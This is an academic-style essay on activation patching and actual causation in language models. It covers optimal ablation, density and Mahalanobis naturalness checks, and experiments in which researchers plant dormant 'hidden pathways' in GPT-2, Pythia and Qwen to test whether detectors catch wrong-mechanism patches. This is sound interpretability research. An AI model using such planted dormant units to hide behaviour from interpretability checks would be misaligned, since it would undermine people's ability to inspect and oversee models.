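In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed replacing a component with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average. A replacement can do damage by deleting information about the input or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one, or give later layers contradictory information of a kind that did not occur in training. Optimal ablation minimises the damage from spoofing. On the task with Mary and John,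 its effect for the median component of GPT-2 was 33.0% of mean ablation's, 17.7% of resampling's and 11.1% of zero ablation's.

If we measure disturbance in the five-unit network by the share of inputs whose output changes, optimal ablation sets A and B to inactive and C and D to active. Somewhat lower values for C and D do equally well. These values provide the defaults that the normality condition left unspecified. But the method selects the values that change the output least, regardless of how common they are, so a selected value may be one that no run produces. It also makes the test for causes conservative, because the test has to use the constant least likely to change the output.

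Patching from a paired prompt uses values from a single run as the default. On the Mary and John task, researchers replace the names in the prompt with different random names and keep the other words. Because the two prompts share most of their words, a patched activation is less likely to conflict with the network's other activations. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a similar proposal in philosophy, which treats a system's starting state as its default and any change from that state as atypical.

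### Why a patched run matches no natural run

These methods don't normally put the whole network into a state it could reach by itself. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about choosing between circuits, describes patching as transplanting a component from one possible world into another. It also notes that every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below.

The normality condition could exclude almost every patch because a patched neuron no longer has the value its equation gives for its inputs. If a researcher runs "The dog" and replaces one neuron's activation with a different value from a run on "The dogs", the state of the whole network matches no natural run, even if each activation is ordinary on its own. This also holds for a first-layer neuron if we count the input as part of the state.

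By default, Halpern and Hitchcock also treat all violations of an equation as equally atypical, so a patched activation of 7 is as atypical as one of 700. Activation statistics could provide exceptions to this default, but only if the normality check excludes the violation itself.

A strict check on the whole state would let the tester change only the input. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen and Mohamed, 2022) formalised counterfactuals of this kind, in which the causal laws stay the same and every difference is traced back to altered initial conditions. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bus that brakes suddenly, so that Tom falls and injures Jerry. An ordinary intervention keeps Tom standing despite the braking, which may be physically impossible. A more natural alternative is that the bus slowed gradually.

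Hao and colleagues propose a compromise that changes earlier events only as far as necessary. Their method looks for the smallest change to a variable and its causes that keeps all their values natural enough. In their models each variable has its own random noise, so a slightly unusual value can still be natural given its causes. Neurons have no such noise. The layer below fully determines a neuron's value, so any other value has probability 0 given that layer, and a search of this kind would have to go back to the prompt.

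Changing the prompt is a fair test of the network, but it can't isolate a component. *Transporting the Past* (2026) describes a background condition that sets two variables at once, so that one can become 0 only if the other does too. In a language model, changing "The dog" to "The dogs" changes the answer to "are", along with thousands of activations, many of which have nothing to do with the verb. If a component passes whenever some real input changes both it and the answer, nearly every component passes, including those with no route to the output.

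### What a partial check can cover

A usable check therefore has to ignore some of the mismatch between the patched component and the rest of the network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, describe several ways to do this, each of which implies a different ordering of worlds:

- Per-unit ranges: for each neuron, record the range that contains all but the lowest 0.1% and the highest 0.1% of its activations. A state passes if every neuron is in its range, and all states that pass are equally normal.
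- Nearest neighbour: measure the distance from the patched activations to the closest recorded ones. States near a recorded run are the most normal.
- Mahalanobis distance: measure the distance from the mean in units that allow for how much each direction varies. The mean is the most normal state.
- Local principal component analysis (PCA): take the 30 nearest recorded states, fit a flat surface that captures 95% of their variation, and measure the distance from it. Moving along the surface costs nothing, however far the move goes.
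- Generative models: train a model to produce realistic activations. Liu and Chen cite Luo and colleagues, who use such a model to move altered activations back towards realistic ones. The distance it has to move them could serve as the ranking.

The tester must also decide where to apply the check. Grant and colleagues note that a check applied only at the patched layer might reject a change that cannot affect anything later in the network. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, for example, adding any v with Wv = 0 leaves the product the same. They add that whether a departure from the natural distribution does harm depends on the claim being tested. A change that leaves the layer's overall result intact may still mislead someone who wants to know what a single weight contributes.

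This favours checking the later activations when the claim is that a component caused an answer. But a witness has to change the answer, so we should expect the late layers of its world to resemble those of a run that gives the other answer. In the extended network with P and Q, D became a cause by itself because the tester removed D and froze Q at 0, which left both P and Q silent. With the frequencies above, both are silent on 76% of inputs, so a check on their layer alone would find it in its most common state.

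The first layer also passes, because A, B and C are active and D is inactive on one input in 1,250. Only a check that compares the two layers would detect that Q should be 4. That check would prevent the tester from freezing Q, but it would also rule out freezing a backup head.

### Separate and joint checks

The same conflict arises within a single layer. Suppose two units are each silent on 40% of inputs, but never on the same input. The network outputs "yes" if at least one of them is active, and on the current input both are. Checking each unit's activation separately allows the tester to silence either or both, since each unit is often silent. Checking the two activations jointly rules out silencing both, because the units are never silent together.

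But silencing both units is the contingency that reveals redundant causes. Under the joint check, neither unit is a cause according to the updated definition, and the pair isn't a cause according to the modified one. The tester can still silence one unit at a time, but that is the but-for test, which both units fail. A joint constraint thus brings back the problem of the overdetermined forest fire.

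Even if real inputs never silence both units together, the network can still output "no" on some of those inputs if a third unit can block the "yes". In that case, one can't reply that the network never outputs "no" and so there is nothing to explain. It makes sense to ask why the network output "yes" on this input, and a good answer would mention the two redundant units, even though they are never both silent.

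Checking each unit separately has the opposite problem, since it allows combinations of values that never occur. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural states fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin. Patching the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) into the state (0, r) produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that enough patching of this kind will produce states outside any natural region except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Per-unit ranges treat every natural region as such a box. If the region is actually a ball in 768 dimensions, the corners of the box are about 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

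In the example where the tester freezes 5,000 of 10,000 last-layer neurons, every activation comes from one of two runs. If both runs are natural, the combination passes every check that looks at one neuron at a time. Liu and Chen built a similar case by spreading a hidden pathway over 128 neurons and keeping each neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural.

The argument with the last-layer neuron U also works when each neuron is checked separately against its natural range. Even if no single neuron can bring the margin close to 0 within its range, many neurons together might. If each of 10,000 last-layer neurons can lower the margin by 0.001 within its range, together they can lower it by 10. The tester can then again bring a margin of 5 as close to 0 as necessary, so that any component that lowers the margin even slightly decides the answer. Natural ranges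 do improve the contrast values. E always has the value 2, so the tester can no longer make it a cause by raising it to 7.

Separate checks also have practical advantages. Halpern and Hitchcock observe that a lawyer can defend claims about what is typical for a single variable more easily than a ranking of whole situations. Joint claims are also hard to establish from data. If two units are never silent together in 10,000 runs, the true frequency of joint silence could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. A layer of 768 on/off units has about 10²³¹ possible states, so a researcher will rarely record the same one twice, and the actual state will probably be missing from the records. A joint check then has to estimate how normal an unrecorded state is, and the most obvious estimate is its probability density.

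### Density and typical runs

Density is a poor measure of normality in high dimensions. Suppose a layer has 768 independent activations that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the density at a state x is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean:

log p(x) = constant − ½D², where D² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₇₆₈²

Each term averages 1, so D² is about 768 in a typical run. The density at the mean is therefore about e³⁸⁴, or 10¹⁶⁷, times the density at a typical run. But typical runs lie at a distance of about √768, or 28, from the mean, and the chance that a run falls within a distance of 2 is less than 1 in 10⁷¹². Ordering states by density would therefore rank the mean above every state the network actually produces.

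D is the Mahalanobis distance, which for activations that vary by different amounts or move together is

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the vector of activations, μ is its mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that uses this distance to check patches in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library fits a mean and covariance for each component and flags a patched activation if D is above 2. This threshold would suit a single activation, since about 95% of a Gaussian distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean.

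The models in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096 dimensions, so with an accurate covariance matrix a typical natural activation lies about 64 units from the mean. At the default threshold, the library would flag practically everything the network does by itself. Mean ablation would pass with a distance of 0. A threshold that accepts 95% of natural activations would be about 65. (With fewer recorded activations than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse. The software then has to adjust it, which changes all the distances.)

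The mistake would also affect how the library labels its results. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious", meaning that the patch may have activated an unrelated circuit, if the effect is at least 10% of the original difference between two answers' scores. If the library flags every patch, it gives this label to every component with a large effect, and those are the components a researcher is looking for.

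A better threshold wouldn't solve every problem with Mahalanobis distance. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz tested how well the distance identifies unfamiliar inputs across many vision models, and found that its reliability varies greatly with the model's internal representation.

Another repair is to treat a state as normal if its distance is close to the usual 28. The mean then counts as highly abnormal, as it should, but the check can overlook a strange value in a single unit. The squared distance, D², has a standard deviation of about 39 across natural runs. Moving one unit from its mean to six standard deviations above it adds only 36 to D², which is within the layer's normal variation, even though the unit would naturally reach such a value only about once in a billion runs. Units therefore still need to be checked separately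 as well as jointly.

Density also depends on the coordinates used to record the activation. Suppose an activation a is always positive and has density e⁻ᵃ. The density is 0.90 at a = 0.1 and 0.37 at a = 1, so the smaller activation appears more normal. If a researcher records the logarithm of the activation instead, the density becomes a·e⁻ᵃ, which is 0.09 at the smaller activation and 0.37 at the larger one. The larger activation now appears more normal, although the neuron and the runs are the same.

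Ranges based on quantiles avoid this problem, because 99% of runs fall within the corresponding range on either scale. But they still depend on which variables describe the network. If a researcher replaces the neurons with learned features, each of which combines several neurons, the ranges for those features classify different states as normal. Mahalanobis distance stays the same if the features are an invertible linear recombination of the neurons, but it changes if the researcher takes logarithms.

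### Comparison with the actual run

The normality condition is laxer on unusual inputs, as in the case of the blocked tracks, and ordering states by density lets us measure how much laxer. In the 768-dimensional layer, this ordering accepts any witness whose D² is no larger than that of the actual run. If an unusual prompt has a D² of 1,000, the tester can start from a typical state with a D² of 768, move one unit from its mean to 15 standard deviations away, and still have an acceptable witness.

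On a prompt with a D² of 700, the witness must also have a D² of 700 or less. Only about 4% of natural runs do, so the condition would reject the other 96% as too abnormal, even though the network produces them on real inputs. The condition would therefore be strictest on ordinary prompts and most permissive on strange ones, where researchers have the least reason to trust a patch.

A fixed cut-off removes this dependence. The tester could accept any state more normal than the least normal 1% of natural runs, whatever the actual prompt is. This departs from Halpern and Hitchcock's condition. It also needs an exception for actual runs that fall outside the cut-off, because otherwise the tester couldn't hold their activations at their actual values.

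### Which inputs count

Every check also needs a reference distribution, and the choice of distribution can change the result. In the five-unit network, a state without A and B was 36 times as probable as the actual one. Suppose those frequencies come from general text, but the actual prompt is a medical question. On medical prompts, A is inactive only 2% of the time and B only 5%, while C and D are inactive as often as before. The actual state is now 931 times as probable as the state without A and B, so the normality condition excludes the latter. The condition also excludes {A, C} and {B, C, D}, which leaves the "yes" with no causes.

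Both sets of frequencies are accurate. The activity of A and B is unusual compared with general text, and on that comparison it helps to explain the "yes", but it is routine compared with other medical prompts. A researcher can specify the comparison, as in Halpern and Pearl's "rather than" statements, but the activations don't determine which one to use.

A paired prompt makes the comparison much narrower. A component that represents "the subject is an animal" may have the same activation on "The dog" and "The dogs", and then patching it between them changes nothing. Patching it between "The dog" and "The car" may have a large effect. Li and Janson point out that building suitable pairs takes human ingenuity and may be impossible for some tasks, especially more general ones.

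The reference inputs can also be grouped by the answer they produce. Liu and Chen compute each neuron's range separately for each answer, and compare a patched run with natural runs that end in the same answer. This comparison is sensible for a witness, which has to produce a different answer from the actual run. But natural runs that produce a rare answer may be hard to find.

### Frequent and proper

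Halpern and Hitchcock write that experiments can confirm the equations of a causal model but not its normality ordering. An ordering based on activation frequencies is an exception, since anyone with the network and the inputs can recount them. A researcher can also fix the reference distribution, the layers to check and the cut-off before testing any component. This partly answers Blanchard and Schaffer's complaint that defaults let a theorist choose the result. It doesn't show that the choices are right, and changing only the ablation method changed the number of causes of the "yes" in the five-unit example, from none to as many as three.

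A frequent activation is also not necessarily the one the network ought to have. Halpern and Hitchcock warn against confusing what is common with what ought to happen, using the example of left-handed pupils, whom schools used to force to write with their right hands because most people wrote that way.

The difference matters when a network is often wrong. Suppose a network gets 60% of long additions wrong because a unit that should carry a digit stays inactive. The unit is then inactive more often than active on long additions. If we rank worlds by frequency, a world where the unit is active is less normal than the actual one, so the unit's inactivity is not a cause of the wrong answer. An engineer would say that it is, because the unit should have been active.

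To agree with the engineer, the researcher needs a standard of proper functioning as well as a record of activations. Optimal ablation doesn't provide that standard, because Li and Janson compare the ablated model with the original model's own predictions, including its mistakes. They note that other researchers compare it with the correct answers instead, which are easy to obtain for addition but disputed for many of the tasks people give language models.

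## Experiments on interventions that leave the activation distribution

Restricting contingencies to natural activations is useful only if unnatural activations mislead researchers and the misleading ones can be identified by measurement. Researchers have tested both conditions in patching experiments, where an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network never uses on real inputs.

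### How patching leaves the natural region

In the example of Grant and colleagues, natural states fill a disc of radius r. Swapping one coordinate between two of these states can produce a state up to r√2 from the centre, since each coordinate adds at most r² to the squared distance. If both original states are equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, the patched state lands outside it about 9.5% of the time.

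Patching a value from one natural state into another can leave the region of natural states unless that region contains every combination of individually natural values. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural state with the right first coordinate, then patching in each remaining coordinate from a natural state that has it. If no patch leaves the region, the finished combination is natural too. A convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) has this property only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

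Regions made of separate points can also have this property. Units A to D in the five-unit network are silent independently of one another, so all 16 of their on/off states are natural and no patch among them produces a new one. P and Q in the extended network lack the property, because patching Q from the natural state P = 0, Q = 2 into the natural state P = 1, Q = 0 gives P = 1, Q = 2, which no input produces.

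Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in language models. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that one set of points has to move to match another.

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 contexts and four token positions, and averaged the distance over all layers.
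- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space to copy from one input to another so that the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. They compared 1,000 patched activations with natural ones.

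In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. In the autoencoder case, the experimenters rebuilt the activations without changing any feature. A test that uses learned features as its variables could therefore fail a strict naturalness rule before the tester changes any of them.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the activation distribution harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. Examples include changes that the next weight matrix cancels and an unusual size in a quantity whose sign is all that later layers use. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer under the intervention.

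The example is a small network with four activations feeding three hidden units. The network answers A if the hidden units sum to more than 0, and B otherwise. The mean-difference patch from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to the four activations.

| State | Activations | Hidden units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A, second kind | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
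| Natural B, first kind | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B, second kind | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First kind of B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second kind of B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The patch changes the answer for both kinds of B. For the first kind, it does so by activating the third hidden unit, which no natural input activates. For the second kind, it gives the hidden units exactly the values they have for a natural A. A check on the four patched activations would reject both states because neither occurs naturally, but a check one layer later would reject only the first, which is the misleading one.

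A hidden pathway may also stay unnoticed until something else changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context value that feeds it. After the patch on the first kind of B, the network switches from A to C once the context value passes 0.75, rather than 1.25 without the patch. This matters little for a claim about one run, where the context is fixed, but it matters more for a researcher who wants to generalise from that run to others.

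To reduce departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patched activation ĥ, they average natural activations that have the values the patch was meant to produce. Calling this average h*, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, training a modified version of the penalty on its own cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. Across 30 training runs, alignments with larger departures also transferred less well to new classes.

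The penalty pulls activations towards an average, which may be a state no run produces. Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures do not guarantee that hidden pathways are absent, and that they have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had been arguing about hidden pathways since Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first unit is disconnected because it doesn't feed into the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

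Suppose a researcher patches activations from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the disconnected unit, but the patch spreads the difference over both units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit, which carries the signal, also changes the output to 5.

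Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. DAS learned a direction among the feedforward neurons of layer 8 that seemed to encode which name came first.

| What they patched | Average reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
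| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the running sum after the layer | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching every neuron slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer as a whole does not carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the running sum genuine because patching it still produced a reduction of 127.5% after they removed the part that the main name-moving heads ignore. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the first one, so a successful patch of this kind is weak evidence about what the layer learned in training.

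In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about distributed representations that interpretability methods ought to find. They also argued that the test for an illusion classifies directions that nobody doubts as illusory. In the three-unit network, they split the direction of the third unit into a part that doesn't affect the output and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full change.

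This objection depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but rescaling removes it here. The test still fails in this network for a different reason. The output depends on only one direction, so the supposedly illusory patch also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions.

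Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they count a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The percentage reduction can also look large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might not work for other pairs.

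Makelov and colleagues had defended the percentage by arguing that three components with such an effect would reliably change the answer. In the terms of actual causation, Wu and colleagues require a but-for cause, while Makelov and colleagues accept something that could be part of one. A naturalness rule would easily catch the three-unit example, because the second unit never has the value 2. In GPT-2, the learned direction combines thousands of neurons, so checking each neuron separately could miss it.

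### Pathways planted in real models

Neither side could settle this in a real network, because nobody knew which patches worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models to create cases where the answer is known. The models were GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had to continue phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

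Each planted unit measures the input to a later layer along one direction and subtracts a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the largest value measured on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs 0 on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention can push the measurement past the threshold and switch the unit on. Half of the 24 units in each configuration respond when a patch overshoots in a common direction, and the other half respond to directions that contribute little to natural activations.

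There were four families of pathway:

- Silent: new units write directly to the model's output.
- Hijack: the planted units drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they drive 128 existing neurons while keeping each one within its natural range.

Liu and Chen ran each intervention twice, once with the planted units on and once with them off, to test whether it depended on a pathway. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only with the units on. The full study covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS.

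They then tested whether various measurements could distinguish the wrong-mechanism successes from the genuine ones. They scored each measurement by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two tasks.

| Pathway family | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping later neurons | Projection, then clamping |
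|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Two measures taken at the patched location, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a local flat surface (local PCA), never scored above 0.62. On the he/she task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen attribute this to the planted pathway, which lets a small, ordinary-looking change in the activation alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

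This counts against a rule that admits contingencies by how natural the patched activation looks. On the he/she task, tightening such a rule would tend to remove genuine successes first. This weakness is easy to overlook when the scores also cover interventions that failed to change the answer. When Liu and Chen included those and asked which interventions a pathway dominated, the nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Only the scores among successes matter here, because a witness has to change the answer.

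Other measurements at the patched location were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which Nadaf's library uses, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Grant and colleagues had suggested isolating the unnatural part of a patched activation, adding it to natural states and checking whether the output changes. Results from that procedure ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Clamping what comes later

Liu and Chen's own test looks at the neurons after the patch:

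1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each later feedforward neuron, record its natural range separately for each answer.
2. Apply the intervention and note the new answer and its margin.
3. Run the intervention again. This time, force each later neuron into its recorded range for that answer, one layer at a time, so that every layer receives the corrected activations of the one before.
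4. Subtract the new margin from the old one and divide by the typical margin on natural prompts.

A score of 1 means the decision lost as much support as a natural run typically has. A departure that doesn't affect later layers scores 0, because clamping has nothing to correct. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each measurement's threshold to catch 90% of pernicious cases. With these thresholds, the distances at the patched location also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless departures, while clamping flagged none.

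The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed families are partly a result of the test design, because those pathways push individual neurons out of range, which is what clamping corrects. For the silent family, clamping almost repeats the operation that defines the label. The in-range family is the harder test. Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 there on the three larger models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on is/are but 0.54 on he/she.

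A variant first moves each layer's activations onto the local PCA surface for natural runs with the same answer, which can expose an unnatural combination. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's is/are task, but only 0.57 on GPT-2's he/she task and 0.48 on Qwen's. In practice, then, the joint check catches only some of what separate checks miss.

A tester could turn clamping into a rule for contingencies by accepting a witness only if the changed answer survives step 3. That would exclude witnesses that rely on active units that should have been silent, but not those that rely on silent units that should have been active. For example, the witness that froze Q at 0 in the extended network would still pass, because P and Q are also 0 in natural runs that end in "no".

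The results also depend on details of the computation. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore rely on averages over many configurations.

### What a search finds

Methods that optimise their patches can find hidden pathways, which copying a whole activation may reach only by chance. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes on the he/she task. On is/are, where the natural signal is stronger, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

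Penalising unnatural activations in later layers helped in GPT-2. On the he/she task, the share of successes that depended mostly on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen also barred the search from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, it still succeeded on 17% to 41% of examples, and at least 92% of those successes depended mostly on the planted pathways. We should expect the same problem if a tester searches for witnesses instead of fixing them in advance, since the search will favour anything that produces a success and that the naturalness rule overlooks.

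Learned patches can also be too strong without any dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, investigated why copying a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than copying the whole. Split the difference between two activations into perpendicular parts p and q, and let w be the direction in which the output is most sensitive. For small changes, the effect of the whole is

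w · (p + q) = w · p + w · q

so p has a larger effect than the whole exactly when q pushes the output back. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned with the usual training objective had 3.0 times the effect of replacing the entire input. Across six small models the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead, the excess largely disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

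Copying p alone leaves q at its actual value, which is equivalent to freezing the 5,000 last-layer neurons that would have raised the margin. These results show that an optimiser does this in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found learned effects at places in the network where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. A tester could guard against this by requiring the contrast value to be the component's whole activation from another run, but this would miss signals that occupy only part of the activation.

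### Models without planted pathways

Planted pathways show what a measurement can detect, but they don't show how often such pathways occur in real networks. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. Their share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen, for whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS.

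Restricted DAS, a harder test, still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task, when one principal component and the ordinary DAS direction were excluded. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues' view would suggest.

Qwen was the exception. On is/are, about 30% of successes scored above 1, both with one component excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). On he/she, the shares were 14% and 12%. All of these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are active on natural inputs but had gone outside their usual range, rather than dormant neurons. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because an unmodified model has no pathway to switch off and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

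The low figures for ordinary patches are reassuring only about pathways that push activations out of their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the silent, hijack and distributed families, but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. If wrong-mechanism successes in real networks come mostly from unusual combinations of ordinary activations, this survey would have missed them. It also clamped only feedforward neurons at the last token, so it could not detect pathways through attention.

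### Distance from the actual run

A patch can move an activation a long way without making it unnatural, and that distance has effects of its own. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the interaction between a component and the rest of the network. It is at most

‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and K is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the states involved. They tested this on six of GPT-2's attention heads by moving each head's activation gradually from its normal value to its value on the other prompt. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. It was negative for the name mover L9H9 and positive for L8H6, a head that tells the name movers which name to avoid.

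Both endpoints in this experiment are values the head actually produces. The interaction was therefore largest when the patched activation was natural, and smaller at the blends in between, which may not be natural. Restricting interventions to natural activations does not limit this interaction.

Choosing a more similar second prompt makes the rankings of heads by removal and by restoration agree more closely, but it can also push relevant components down the ranking. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped only the names in the Mary and John sentences, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919, compared with 0.509 for prompts with no repeated name. But all four induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, dropped out of the top 26. One of them had ranked second with the less similar prompts.

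Interactions can reverse a component's effect. Patching the heads outside the known circuit lowered the score difference between the two names by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was patched too. Those heads therefore support the right answer under one contingency and oppose it under another, even though every patched value comes from a real prompt.

### From patches to causal verdicts

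These experiments measured whether an intervention changed the answer and, in Liu and Chen's case, by which route. None of them applied a definition of actual causation, under which whether a component counts as a cause also depends on which other components the tester may hold fixed.

Liu and Chen's labels can still be expressed in terms of the modified definition. The planted units are at 0 on every benchmark prompt, so switching them off is the same as freezing them at their actual values, which the definition permits. A wrong-mechanism success is then a case where the contrast value changes the answer when the planted units run freely but not when they are frozen. The definition requires only one contingency in which the answer changes, so the patched activation still counts as a but-for cause.

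That verdict is true of the edited model, which would have answered differently. It doesn't follow that the patched activation produces the answer that way on natural inputs, and Makelov and Wu disagree in large part about which of these claims a patch is supposed to support. To test a naturalness rule on this point, a researcher could use the benchmark to compare the causes that the rule admits in the edited model with those it admits in the original. The two models give the same answers to every prompt and the planted units contribute to none of them, so any difference between the lists is due to units that did nothing in the actual run.
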